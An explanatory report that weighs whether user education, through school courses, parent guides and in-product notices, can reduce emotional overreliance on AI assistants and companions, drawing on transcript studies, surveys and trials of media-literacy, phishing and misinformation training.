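# Can user education offset emotional overreliance on AI assistants?

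## What is emotional overreliance on an AI assistant, and what would it take for education to offset it?

Emotional overreliance on AI means depending on a conversational program for comfort so heavily, or so exclusively, that it damages a person's independence. The program may be a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which most people use for information and work, or an AI companion such as Replika or Character.AI, which people build or use for continuing social and emotional contact. One proposed remedy is user education, which includes any attempt to make use safer by informing or training the user, from a term of school lessons to a one-line warning. How much education would have to achieve depends on what counts as overreliance and how many people show it.

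### Reliance, overreliance and harm

Researchers who study AI as a decision aid have a fairly clear test for overreliance, which is whether the user accepted a wrong answer from the system. This test doesn't work for comfort, which has no wrong answer in the same sense. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Reliance to Overreliance* that if intensity alone defined overreliance, someone would have to decide how much emotional support from an AI is too much. They look instead at the character of the reliance.

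Emotional reliance, in their scheme, is turning to an AI for emotional support or to manage one's feelings. It is not harmful in itself, as when someone talks over a bad day with a chatbot and then goes to bed. Emotional overreliance is reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. The same person would be overreliant if they kept going back after trying to stop, let friendships lapse in favour of the chatbot, or could not decide whether they had a right to be angry without asking it.

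Relational harm is an adverse outcome that arises within or through a person's relationship with an AI. It differs from overreliance, which concerns how someone uses the system, and either can occur without the other.

Nguyen and colleagues built a Taxonomy of Relational Risks to make these ideas observable in chat transcripts. It lists 14 behaviours relevant to overreliance, including treating the AI as a real companion, disclosing one's private life to it, trusting its personal advice, depending on it for comfort, claiming that only the AI understands, and returning compulsively after attempts to quit. A second list covers 35 harms to the individual (such as distress or lost confidence), to a particular relationship, or to wider social life. The coders counted a harm only if the dialogue contained evidence that the exchange with the AI had caused or worsened it, so describing distress that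 began elsewhere was not enough.

### What real conversations contain

The transcripts came from adult users of Character.AI and Replika who had donated their chat histories to an earlier study. The researchers removed 41 that consisted only of role-play, since a fictional character's lines reveal little about the person writing them, and kept 114 conversations from 110 people. Three to five coders read each conversation, and the researchers kept a label only if a majority of the coders agreed on it. They found at least one overreliance-related behaviour in 72 conversations (63.2%) and observable harm in 12 (10.5%).

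The 63.2% includes any conversation in which at least one message showed one of the behaviours, but only 9.8% of users' messages did. Five conversations contained about 60% of those messages. The most widespread behaviour, present in 58 of the 72 conversations, was treating the AI as a genuine companion, such as by asking a chatbot about its life as a spy. The behaviours closest to the definition of overreliance were rare. Claims that the AI was uniquely supportive appeared in five conversations, statements that it reduced the need for other people in five, and compulsive return in one.

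Some of that scarcity probably comes from the data. Only 63 participants had files with usable time stamps, and half of those histories spanned about two and a half hours or less, which is too short to show compulsive use. So the study is a good source on how people talk to companions, but it can't reliably measure how many cannot stop.

The 14 behaviours should be treated only as signs of risk, for several reasons. At least 60 of the 72 conversations that contained them showed no harm. Where the behaviours and harm occurred together, it is often unclear which came first. One participant told her chatbot that she felt sad to be venting to an AI because she seemed to have nobody else. The chatbot may have deepened her isolation, or she may have just noticed it while using the chatbot. The lists of behaviours and harms also overlap in meaning. "Dependency" is one of the 35 harms, and the coders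 recorded it 19 times, so some of the association between dependent behaviour and harm follows from the definitions. Some harm may also have gone uncounted, because transcripts leave out effects outside the conversation, such as a missed school day or a neglected friend.

Doctors established high blood pressure as a risk factor by following patients for years and seeing who had strokes. Nguyen and colleagues call for similar studies of users, and suspect that combinations, such as companionship together with deference and distress, matter more than any one behaviour. A course that persuaded everyone to stop confiding in chatbots would reduce several behaviours on the list, but it would also take a source of comfort from many people whom the habit had never hurt.

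### How many people overrely

Most American adults don't use chatbots for emotional support or companionship. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that about half use chatbots. One in ten adults use them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. The share who get emotional support from them is about twice as high among adults under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

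An Elon University poll produced a much larger number because its question was looser. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) classes 27% of adult internet users as companion users, a group that includes people who use a chatbot just to amuse themselves. Within that group, 24% would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot if they no longer could, and 11% would rather converse with AI than with friends or family. Those are roughly 6% and 3% of adult internet users. These answers are closer to overreliance, though a person can prefer a chatbot's conversation without any compulsion.

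The share of young people who report using AI for emotional support or when upset ranges from about one in eight to more than half across surveys. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 12% of US teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of those aged 12 to 21 used them for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year before. The Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, surveyed more than 5,500 students in schools enrolled in its own programmes. Its *Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that nearly three in five used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. Differences in question wording may explain much of this range. A pupil who asks for help with an essay while stressed could truthfully say yes to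 the charity's question and no to Pew's.

The charity also found that students who turned to AI when distressed had poorer mental health. Its head of research, Kayla Anderson, cautioned in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to distress or whether distressed students seek out AI.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, included a question about dependence. Among those who use AI, 20% said a month without it would be very or somewhat hard, as did 42% of daily users. But the question covered homework and entertainment as well as comfort, so the results don't show how many children depend on AI emotionally.

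OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides the nearest thing to a direct count. It estimates that roughly 0.15% of weekly users may be unusually attached to ChatGPT, and that about 0.03% of messages show such attachment. OpenAI looked for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, which is close to overreliance as defined above and far narrower than the test behind the 63.2%.

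In September 2026 OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion, and 0.15% of them would be about 1.8 million people. This figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because it applies an old share to a newer total and OpenAI has changed its models in the meantime. OpenAI also noted that when a condition is this rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimated share considerably, and even an accurate detector can flag more people without the condition than with it. Missed cases would make the estimate too low, and it excludes dedicated companion apps.

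### The forms of user education

School courses teach people in groups, usually away from the product. They mostly aim to teach AI literacy, which means knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, and skill in judging and using them. Guides for parents reach children indirectly, since the parent has to read the guide and then talk with the child. Other forms of education appear inside the product. A tip suggests a better habit, as when ChatGPT encourages a break during a long session. A warning states a risk, perhaps once at sign-up. A reminder tells the user that the chatbot is not human, and some laws now require one.

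The line between education and product design is blurred here. If a break prompt works because it interrupts the session, and would work just as well without any text, it hasn't taught the user anything.

These forms of education differ in when they reach people and whom they reach. A course comes before most pupils have any problem, and most never will. If OpenAI's figure of 0.15% held among pupils, a teacher would meet one such user in about 22 classes of thirty. The share among teenagers may well be higher, but nobody has published it. A notice inside the product can appear at the moment of use, but users give it only a few seconds of attention, and it competes with the conversation they came for.

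### From a lesson to less dependence

For education to reduce overreliance, six things have to happen in turn. "Offset" means something different at each.

1. The teaching reaches the person. In Common Sense Media's survey 56% of children said a parent had talked to them about using AI safely, and 56% said their school had. Offsetting overreliance would require reaching the people who overrely or soon will, and they are hard to pick out: HealthDay reported that 63% of young people who take mental health questions to chatbots had told no one.

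2. The person learns. Only 35% of the children Common Sense Media surveyed knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. There is plenty to teach, then, but facts about accuracy may have little bearing on attachment. The knowledge that counts at this link includes how to recognise overreliance in oneself.

3. The person intends to act. They have to see their own use as a problem and settle on a change, such as no chatbot after midnight. Some already wonder: 20% of the companion users polled by the Imagining the Digital Future Center had used AI to assess whether their use of AI was healthy or dependent.

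4. The person acts. Here offset means fewer of the compulsive or exclusive sessions. A fall in total minutes could come entirely from homework.

5. The person keeps acting. The lesson ends and the product stays on the phone. The new habit has to last as long as the pull does.

6. The person depends less as a result. They feel less compelled, trust their own judgement more or return to other people, and the teaching is the reason. This can fail even when all the rest succeeds. Surgo Health, a research company, and The Jed Foundation surveyed more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, of whom 12% had used generative AI for their mental health; 65% of those users said they did so because they had no one they trusted to confide in. A lesson can recommend a confidant but cannot supply one.

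Education fully offsets overreliance only if the reduction at the sixth link is as large as the overreliance the product would otherwise cause. A smaller reduction is mitigation, which may still be worthwhile.

Losses at each step add up quickly. Suppose teaching reaches 56 of 100 young people who overrely on AI assistants. If half of those remaining pass each later step, fewer than two end up depending less. If four in five pass each one, about 18 do. The pass rates are invented, and people skip steps (a break prompt can end a session without teaching anything), but the arithmetic shows how a well-attended course with good quiz results might leave dependence almost unchanged.

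### How a trial would find out

Suppose a school has 200 pupils who use AI companions, and researchers want to know whether three lessons reduce dependence. If they let pupils volunteer, the worried ones might sign up, and they might have cut down anyway. In a randomised trial, a computer instead picks 100 pupils at random to take the lessons. The other 100 carry on without them and form the control group, which shows what would have happened without the teaching. If exams or boredom reduce everyone's use that month, the reduction appears in both groups and cancels out when researchers compare them.

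A month later every pupil fills in a questionnaire that scores dependence from 0 to 40. The taught pupils average 18 and the control group 20. Whether that gap is large depends on how much pupils' scores vary, which is usually measured by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the effect size (d) is 2/10, or 0.2, which is small by a common convention. The average taught pupil would then score lower than about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if the teaching had no effect. With only 100 pupils in each group, chance alone could easily produce such a gap, and a trial would need about 400 in each to detect it reliably.

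Six months later, the researchers repeat the questionnaire as a follow-up. If the averages are now 19.5 and 20, with the same spread, d has shrunk to 0.05 and almost none of the lessons' effect remains. If the researchers had only given a quiz on how chatbots work, they might have found a large and lasting effect, but it would have concerned only the second link.

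## Do media and digital literacy programmes change behaviour or only knowledge?

Media and digital literacy programmes usually teach people something, but there is much less evidence that they change what people do. Media literacy is the ability to analyse and judge media messages, and digital literacy is the ability to use online services. Researchers have tested these programmes for decades, on subjects including advertising, diet, false news and online fraud, so the results are a useful guide to what a course on AI companions might achieve. Most of the trials measured whether people learned, and very few recorded whether they changed their behaviour.

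### What the pooled studies found

*Media Literacy Interventions* (Jeong, Cho and Hwang, 2012), a meta-analysis of 51 programmes, found an average effect size of 0.37, which would put the average taught person ahead of about 64% of untaught people. But this figure combines effects on knowledge, criticism of the media, attitudes, confidence and behaviour, so a programme with a large effect on knowledge and none on behaviour could raise it as much as one with a moderate effect on both. Effects were larger in programmes with more sessions and smaller in those with more components.

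Newer meta-analyses focus on false news. *Can Media Literacy Intervention Improve Fake News Credibility Assessment?* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) pooled 33 studies and found an effect of 0.53 on how well people judge the credibility of fake news. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (Huang, Jia and Yu, 2024) pooled 49 experiments with 81,155 participants and found effects of 0.76 on telling true information from false, 0.27 on belief in misinformation and 1.04 on sharing it.

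The very large effect reported for sharing probably reflects mostly stated intentions rather than behaviour, because a typical experiment shows people a headline and asks how likely they would be to share it. *Combatting the Misinformation Crisis* (Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 80 experiments on media literacy and misinformation. Sixteen measured intentions to like, share or comment on a post, and only two measured any actual behaviour.

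Droog and colleagues also counted results separately for each outcome. In the table below, a "significant" improvement is one that chance alone would rarely produce.

| Outcome | Significant improvement | No significant change |
|---|---|---|
| Judging false information correctly | 40 | 11 |
| Intending to like, share or comment on misinformation less | 13 | 4 |
| Beliefs about the topic | 10 | 14 |
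| Attitudes to the topic | 4 | 9 |
| Intentions to act, such as getting vaccinated | 4 | 6 |
| Behaviour | 0 | 1 |

This count ignores the size of each effect, and a null result can come from an ineffective course or from a trial with too few people. Even so, about four in five results for spotting false information showed success, compared with fewer than one in three for attitudes. The only result on behaviour measured which video people wanted to watch next.

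The courses also made people worse at recognising accurate information in ten results and better at it in two. People still became better overall at telling true from false in nine results out of eleven, but they had partly learned to distrust everything a little more.

Food safety education is a useful comparison because reviewers have estimated separate effects on knowledge and behaviour. For adult courses, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of food safety education* gives summary effects of 0.61 on knowledge, 0.43 on attitudes and 0.28 on behaviour. For children and young people, the figures are 1.06, 0.31 and 0.31. Results varied widely between studies and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, so the exact numbers deserve little trust, but the larger effect on knowledge fits the pattern in media literacy.

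The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), is also cautious about behaviour. It concludes that literacy courses can improve media knowledge and skills but have mixed results when people must pick out health misinformation. Course length may be one reason. In a meta-analysis it cites of 28 health-related programmes, courses of five hours or more were more likely to work than those of under an hour. But in a randomised trial, an eight-week online course failed to raise even health literacy. The statement also warns that correcting people's beliefs may not be enough to change their decisions, and recommends combining correction with methods such as counselling, skills training and incentives.

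### Why the averages may be too high

Many of these studies rely on what people say about themselves, and a lesson can change what they say without changing what they do. Pupils who have just taken a course on critical viewing know which answers their teacher hopes to see. Droog and colleagues found that only 11 of their 80 experiments measured whether media literacy had improved, and most of those relied on people's ratings of their own media literacy.

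*Impact of media literacy education on knowledge and behavioral intention of adolescents* (Geraee, Kaveh and colleagues, 2015) compares 101 girls at secondary schools in Shiraz, Iran, who had three sessions on media literacy with 97 girls who had none. The researchers tested knowledge with open questions, scored from 0 to 5. The taught group's average rose from 0.67 to 3.15 and was still 2.87 a month later, while the other group's hardly changed.

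To measure behaviour, the researchers described a critical way of dealing with media messages and asked each girl how far she already followed it. In the taught group, three girls said before the course that they had done so for more than six months, and ten said so immediately after it. The course had only three sessions, so seven more girls can hardly have gained six months of practice during it. They may have come to judge their old habits more favourably, or picked the answer that sounded best.

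Unpublished studies can also inflate an average. Suppose a course has a true effect of 0.1, and a hundred research teams each test it on 100 taught and 100 untaught pupils. Around ten teams will find a significant benefit by chance. If only those ten publish, a meta-analysis of their papers will show an effect of about 0.35, more than three times the true one. Researchers call this the file drawer problem, because the unpublished results stay in file drawers. Van der Linden and colleagues raise it as a possible flaw in the research on health literacy.

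It is unclear how much selective reporting distorts the media literacy averages. Jeong and colleagues found no difference in effect between published and unpublished studies, which is somewhat reassuring, although reviewers can only include the unpublished studies they find. Preregistration, in which researchers record their plans before collecting data, makes it harder to drop a disappointing outcome later, but only 27.5% of the experiments that Droog and colleagues reviewed were preregistered.

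### Four lessons on weight-loss advertising

Lin, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Media Literacy Intervention on Weight-Control Products Digital Marketing Targeting Adolescents*, tested a media literacy course on marketing that teenagers see every day. They randomly assigned eleven 11th-grade classes at one high school in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, six to the course and five to ordinary lessons. Both questionnaires were completed by 326 pupils.

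The course took four 50-minute lessons. Pupils first learned to recognise the purposes and tactics of adverts for weight-control products. They then studied how algorithms and paid sponsorship work, practised ways of resisting the adverts, and made their own posts that used the marketing's tactics against it. The course was active and well focused by the standards of school programmes.

The pupils filled in the questionnaire again a week after the course ended. Dividing the course's estimated effects by the spread of scores before the course gives effect sizes of roughly 0.24 for knowledge of advertising, 0.30 for sceptical attitudes towards it, 0.41 for critical thinking and 0.35 for confidence in resisting persuasion. All four effects were statistically significant, but more than half of the effect on attitudes came from a decline in scepticism in the comparison classes.

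Purchase intention hardly changed. On a scale where 1 meant "very unlikely" to buy the products and 2 meant "unlikely", the taught pupils' average fell from 1.89 to 1.85, while the comparison pupils' rose from 1.93 to 1.95. The difference has an effect size of about 0.14, and chance could easily have produced it. Lin and colleagues suggest that intentions had little room to fall because most pupils did not plan to buy anything at the start.

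That explanation is plausible, and it matters for lessons about AI companions, because most pupils who took them would not be overreliant either. Suppose 10 pupils in a year group of 200 are tempted by diet pills, and a course lowers their intention to buy by a full standard deviation. The average for the whole year group then falls by only 0.05 standard deviations, which no trial of this size could detect. The Taiwanese result is therefore compatible with a real benefit for a few pupils or with no benefit at all, and the trial did not track pupils' purchases to find out which.

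### Eight months of simulated phishing

A trial of phishing training at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California, recorded what people did instead of relying on self-reports. Phishing emails imitate a trusted sender to get the reader to click a harmful link or give away a password. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing emails that the centre sent to 19,789 employees in 2023.

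The centre assigned the employees at random to five groups and measured whether they clicked the links in fake emails. In four groups, employees who clicked saw a training page with either plain advice or an interactive exercise, about either phishing in general or the email that had just fooled them. In the fifth group, those who clicked saw only an error message.

Training reduced clicking slightly. Across the ten emails in the trial, an average of just under 14% of recipients in the control group clicked, compared with about 12% in the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. After adjustment for factors such as the email and the month, trained employees had 9.5% lower odds of clicking, which converts to an effect size of about 0.06. The trial included so many employees that this small difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

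The wording of the email made far more difference than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy, and training barely affected that second figure. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

Part of the reason is that the training reached few people at a time. Only those who clicked saw it, and about a tenth of recipients clicked on a typical email. The training also interrupted people who had opened their email to do something else. More than half of the training sessions lasted under ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them.

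The training may have worked better for people who paid attention. Employees who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who started one without finishing. But people who finish the exercise may be more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, since finishing a plain page of advice brought no benefit. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, because finishing the exercise meant answering every question, which may have singled out more careful people than scrolling to the end of a page did.

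All staff also had to take a general security course every year. Those who had completed it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had not taken it for over a year. This evidence is weaker than the trial's, because staff were not randomly assigned dates for the course, and a course with a permanent benefit would produce the same pattern. Still, it gives no sign that a compulsory course succeeds where the optional pages failed.

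Earlier laboratory studies found larger benefits from phishing training. Ho and colleagues point out that those studies used volunteers who had set time aside, and that in one study they spent 15 minutes on the material. Any trial that pays people to read carefully about AI companions is likely to overstate the benefit of education in the same way.

### Why knowledge may not become action

Perhaps people have the knowledge but don't think of it at the right moment. Two findings fit this explanation. Ho and colleagues describe a study by Lain and colleagues in which phishing training reduced clicking a little, but no more than emails that only warned staff of consequences if they failed again. The employees seem to have benefited from being on their guard, with no measurable added benefit from the lesson's content. Van der Linden and colleagues review experiments in which a short prompt to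 think about accuracy improved people's choices about which news to share. In a field study on Twitter, such a prompt improved the quality of the sources people posted. The prompt didn't explain how to judge news, so they must have known enough already. The effects are small, however, and attempts to repeat them have had mixed success.

If forgetting is the problem, the time and place of a lesson matter more than its length. A pupil may explain well in class why it is unwise to rely on one source of comfort, then open an AI assistant at one in the morning without thinking of the lesson.

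People may also remember the advice but find it too much trouble to follow. The Taiwanese pupils were most confident that they could refrain from commenting on marketing posts, which requires no effort, and least confident about using ad-blocking software, which would have blocked many of the adverts. Hospital staff who check the sender of every message have less time for patients. Staying away from a chatbot takes a different kind of effort, since the user has to put up with the feeling that made them reach for it.

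Van der Linden and colleagues note that people sometimes share stories they know to be false because they find them entertaining or expect approval from others. Teaching people to spot falsehoods would not prevent this kind of sharing.

According to the same review, misinformation has very large effects on what people believe, much smaller effects on their attitudes, and small effects on their intentions and behaviour. If acquiring a false belief changes behaviour only slightly, correcting it probably won't change behaviour much either.

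Research on behaviour change in other fields supports a similar conclusion. *Scientific Impact on Socially Beneficial Behaviors* ranks programmes that improve access, social support or habits as the most effective, and those aimed at knowledge, beliefs, general attitudes or general skills as the least. The programmes also differed in other ways, such as the behaviour they tried to change, so the ranking is only a rough guide. But it is discouraging for a course about AI companions, which would mainly provide knowledge to young people who often lack someone to confide in.

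### Programmes that did change behaviour

Some programmes have better results. Lucidi, Mallia and colleagues (2017), in *The Effectiveness of a New School-Based Media Literacy Intervention*, tested a course for Italian high-school pupils on doping and sports supplements. Over twelve 90-minute sessions, pupils met athletes, psychologists and pharmacologists, then designed their own campaign. The share of taught pupils who said they used supplements fell from 6.7% to 3.8%, while in the comparison group it rose from 4.9% to 8.7%.

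Those percentages come from very few pupils. The number of users fell from about 26 to 15 among the 389 pupils who took the course and rose from about five to nine among the 103 who didn't. The schools were a convenience sample, and the pupils reported their own use after 18 hours of hearing about the subject. Lucidi and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of two older American anti-doping programmes, ATLAS and ATHENA, which slightly reduced young athletes' intentions to dope but did not change their behaviour.

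A phishing field experiment is a more convincing exception because it tested people with a simulated attack. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises the experiment, which Jensen, Dinger, Wright and Thatcher ran with 355 students and staff at a university. Some received further rules for recognising phishing. Others received mindfulness training, which taught them to pause and consider the request in a message. Ten days later, the researchers sent everyone a fake email requesting their university login. The mindfulness group was less likely to fall for it than either the group given more rules or the group given no training.

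This training targeted a habit, which may be why it worked better than rules that people had to remember and apply. The experiment was small compared with the San Diego one. It also tested people only once, after ten days, so it cannot show whether the habit lasted for months afterwards.

The best counterexample is a preregistered, randomised field experiment on healthy eating, described in *Wanting to matter and learning to care*. It was based on Yeager, Dahl and Dweck's theory that health lessons often fail with adolescents because being told what to do feels condescending. The programme presented healthy eaters as independent people who stand up to the junk food industry. The researchers found a substantial improvement in what pupils chose each day in the school cafeteria.

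The cafeteria programme and the Taiwanese course both aimed to help teenagers resist an industry's marketing, but only the cafeteria programme had a clear result. Two differences may explain this. The cafeteria programme appealed to pupils' existing desire to be independent and win respect, whereas the Taiwanese course concentrated on recognising and countering adverts. The cafeteria researchers also measured something every pupil did every day, while the researchers in Taiwan asked about a purchase most pupils were not considering.

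A similar message about AI companions might be that a company profits from your attention and you needn't give it. This might appeal to a teenager who uses a chatbot mainly out of boredom. But a lonely user has no substitute as easy as the one available to the pupils in the cafeteria, who could act on their new motive by picking another dish from the same counter.

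## How long do the effects of literacy programmes last?

The effects of short literacy lessons often shrink by half or more within a month, but a four-session school course in India kept about four-fifths of its effect after four months. Both findings concern how well people judge information. Researchers have rarely checked months later whether people still behave differently. Van der Linden and colleagues cite three reviews of health-related media literacy courses that found short-term benefits but no study of whether they lasted. There is more long-term evidence on behaviour for financial education, but reviewers disagree about what it shows.

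### Three weeks after a page of tips

In 2017 Facebook showed users in 14 countries a list of tips for spotting false news, such as being sceptical of shocking headlines. Guess and colleagues (2020), in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, tested versions of these tips in the United States and India. They randomly chose who would read the tips, then asked everyone to rate the accuracy of headlines on a four-point scale. Their main measure was discernment, the gap between a person's ratings of mainstream and false headlines.

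Among 4,907 American adults, the tips widened this gap by 0.146 points. When 4,283 of them rated headlines again, typically 20 days later, the increase had shrunk to 0.050 points, about a third of its original size. In the first survey, 24% of those assigned the tips believed a given false headline, compared with 32% of the others. In the second survey, the figures were 29% and 33%.

Even that remaining third may overstate how much of the tips' effect lasted. People had already rated half of the second survey's headlines in the first survey. Someone who dismissed a false story after reading the tips could have recognised it three weeks later and dismissed it again without remembering any tip.

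An online sample of 3,273 Indians, most of them graduates, gained 0.063 points at first, but Guess and colleagues detected no benefit a few weeks later. The second survey was a stricter test because it used new headlines. However, only 1,369 people returned, so it could have missed a small effect. In a face-to-face survey of 3,744 people in a largely rural part of northern India, the tips made no detectable difference even at the start.

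Some of the Americans had also let the polling company record which websites they visited. The tips produced no measurable change in their visits to false news sites. Guess and colleagues suggest that people's habits of seeking information may be hard to change.

### Forgetting and booster sessions

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with a total of 11,759 Americans. Three of the experiments tested boosters, which are short sessions that refresh an earlier lesson. The lessons used psychological inoculation, which warns people that someone may try to mislead them and shows them a weakened example of how.

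One lesson was a text about a misleading petition that suggests scientists disagree about climate change. Participants saw the petition either straight after the text or days later, then estimated what share of climate scientists accept that humans are causing global warming. Another lesson was *Bad News*, a game in which players spread fake news on a simulated social network. The third was a short video about manipulative emotional language. The table gives the effect sizes (d). Participants who got a booster received it eight or nine days after the lesson.

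| Lesson | Straight afterwards | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days, no booster | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

The text lost about half of its effect in the first eight days, but only about a quarter of the remainder over the next three weeks. This resembles the forgetting curve from memory research, which is steep at first and then flattens. Maertens and colleagues also quizzed participants on the lessons' content. How much people remembered was the best predictor of whether they still resisted misinformation, and their motivation to resist mattered less.

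The video boosters support the same conclusion. One that reminded people that misinformation was a threat, without explaining again how to spot it, left an effect of 0.26, hardly better than no booster. Another that explained again how to recognise emotional manipulation left an effect of 0.44. If the same holds for AI companions, a follow-up message that only says they can be risky would achieve less than one that reviews how to notice overreliance and what to do about it.

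These results are less certain than they appear in the table. Chance could explain the difference between the text with and without a booster. The game experiment ended with about 135 people per group instead of the planned 220, so it could easily have missed a modest lasting effect. However, *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) found no evidence that the game helped people tell true Indian headlines from fake ones in the first place.

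Maertens and colleagues also found that a quiz after the lesson can act as a booster, because it makes people retrieve what they learned. They avoided this effect in the text experiment by testing a separate group at each point. But many trials, including the American test of Facebook's tips, question the same people twice, so they may overstate how long a lesson's effects last for people who aren't tested.

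Brief reminders may extend the benefit well beyond a month. Van der Linden and colleagues describe inoculation studies in which such reminders kept the effect going for three months or more. They also warn that nudges, small prompts that steer behaviour, seem to work less well the more often people see them. The accuracy prompt on Twitter improved what people shared over 24 hours, but in another study the effect of such a prompt seemed to wear off after several headlines. This is a concern for notices inside a chatbot, which a frequent user might see several times a day.

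### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a course on AI companions reduces dependence by d = 0.40 and that the effect halves every two months. After *t* months the effect is 0.40 × (1/2)^(*t*/2), which gives 0.20 at two months, 0.10 at four and 0.05 at six. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.05 would take about 6,300 pupils in each group, compared with about 400 for 0.20. A school trial of ordinary size would probably detect a benefit at the end of the course but not six months later.

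Suppose the school runs a booster session at month two. The table shows two possibilities. In one, the session restores the full effect, which then fades as quickly as before. In the other, it also slows forgetting, so the effect halves every four months.

| Month | No booster | Booster restores the effect | Booster also slows forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
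| 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

If a booster only restores the effect, keeping it from falling below 0.20 would require the school to repeat the session every two months for as long as pupils used companions. A booster that also slows forgetting would be much more useful. Maertens and colleagues think forgetting may level off after enough boosters, but they could not test this because they gave each participant only one.

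Real effects may not halve at regular intervals. If the effect of the text about climate science had kept fading at the rate of its first eight days, it would have been about 0.07 after 29 days, but the measured effect was 0.28. The example may therefore underestimate the effects in later months, particularly if researchers take their first measurement after the fastest forgetting is over.

### Four sessions in Bihar

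The most encouraging result comes from Bihar, India's poorest state. In *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues randomly assigned 583 villages, with 13,592 pupils aged 13 to 18, to either a course on health misinformation or lessons in conversational English. The English lessons gave the comparison pupils a similar amount of teaching and contact with classmates.

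The misinformation course consisted of four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks, held in community libraries after school. Pupils learned what misinformation is and what harm it does, how biases distort judgement, how to check a source, and how to discuss false claims with relatives. In one exercise, a pupil responded to a "parent" who had shared misinformation at a family dinner. Pupils had homework between sessions and took home a summary of each lesson.

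In the weeks after the last session, the researchers asked pupils to rate eight health stories, six of which the course had not covered. Discernment was 0.32 standard deviations higher among the taught pupils than in the comparison group. About four months later, the researchers telephoned a random sample of pupils and surveyed 2,059. The difference was still 0.26 standard deviations, but the margin of error is wide enough that the effect may not have declined.

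The taught pupils were also 0.31 standard deviations better at judging political stories, although the course had avoided politics and the stories had spread during an election after the course ended. The researchers also interviewed one parent or guardian of each pupil. The parents and guardians of taught pupils were 0.27 standard deviations better at judging health stories, almost the same advantage as their children had.

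The course also made pupils slightly more sceptical of true stories, but this side effect was no longer detectable four months later. Facebook's tips followed the same pattern. In a Hungarian trial, *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family*, people who received the intervention were better at judging political news four weeks later (d = 0.21), and their ratings of true news had not changed. So the general distrust that literacy lessons sometimes cause may fade sooner than the benefit.

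Other results in Bihar were weaker. The improvement in how pupils chose which sources to trust fell by about half, from 0.21 to 0.10. To test behaviour, Amar and colleagues offered pupils a chance to win a subscription to either a newspaper or an entertainment magazine, and invited them to volunteer as "truth ambassadors" who would correct false claims in a crisis. The course had no overall effect on these choices, but it did affect boys' choices. The researchers suggest that social norms made public action harder for girls. They could not track what pupils did in daily life, such as whether pupils got vaccinated.

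### Why the Bihar course may have lasted longer

If both effects had faded at a steady rate, the benefit of Facebook's tips would have halved in about 13 days and that of the Bihar course in about 13 months. These figures exaggerate the difference, because Guess and colleagues took their first measurement straight after people read the tips, whereas the Bihar researchers took theirs over several weeks after the course. By then, any rapid forgetting had probably already happened. In Maertens and colleagues' experiment, about three-quarters of the climate text's effect on day eight remained three weeks later, so that effect would also look fairly durable if it had first been measured on day eight.

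Repetition is still a plausible reason for the difference. Each session in Bihar went back over earlier material, so the course had built-in boosters. Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* had earlier tested a one-hour training session with 1,224 people in India, and it did not improve their ability to spot misinformation. In the Bihar course, pupils seemed to need at least two sessions to benefit, and three for most outcomes. This evidence is only suggestive, because pupils who attend more sessions may be keener or have more support at home.

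Families may also have helped the effect last. Pupils took written summaries home and had homework that involved talking to relatives, and a parent who had learned something could bring the subject up again months later. Nobody has tested this explanation. This kind of family support would be harder to achieve with AI companions, since many young people who confide in chatbots tell no one about it.

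Another possibility is that pupils retained a skill they had practised while forgetting the theory. They did no better than the comparison group on questions about media and cognitive biases, yet were much better at judging new stories. This is slightly at odds with Maertens and colleagues' emphasis on remembering the content of a lesson, but the questions on bias may have been too abstract to show what pupils remembered.

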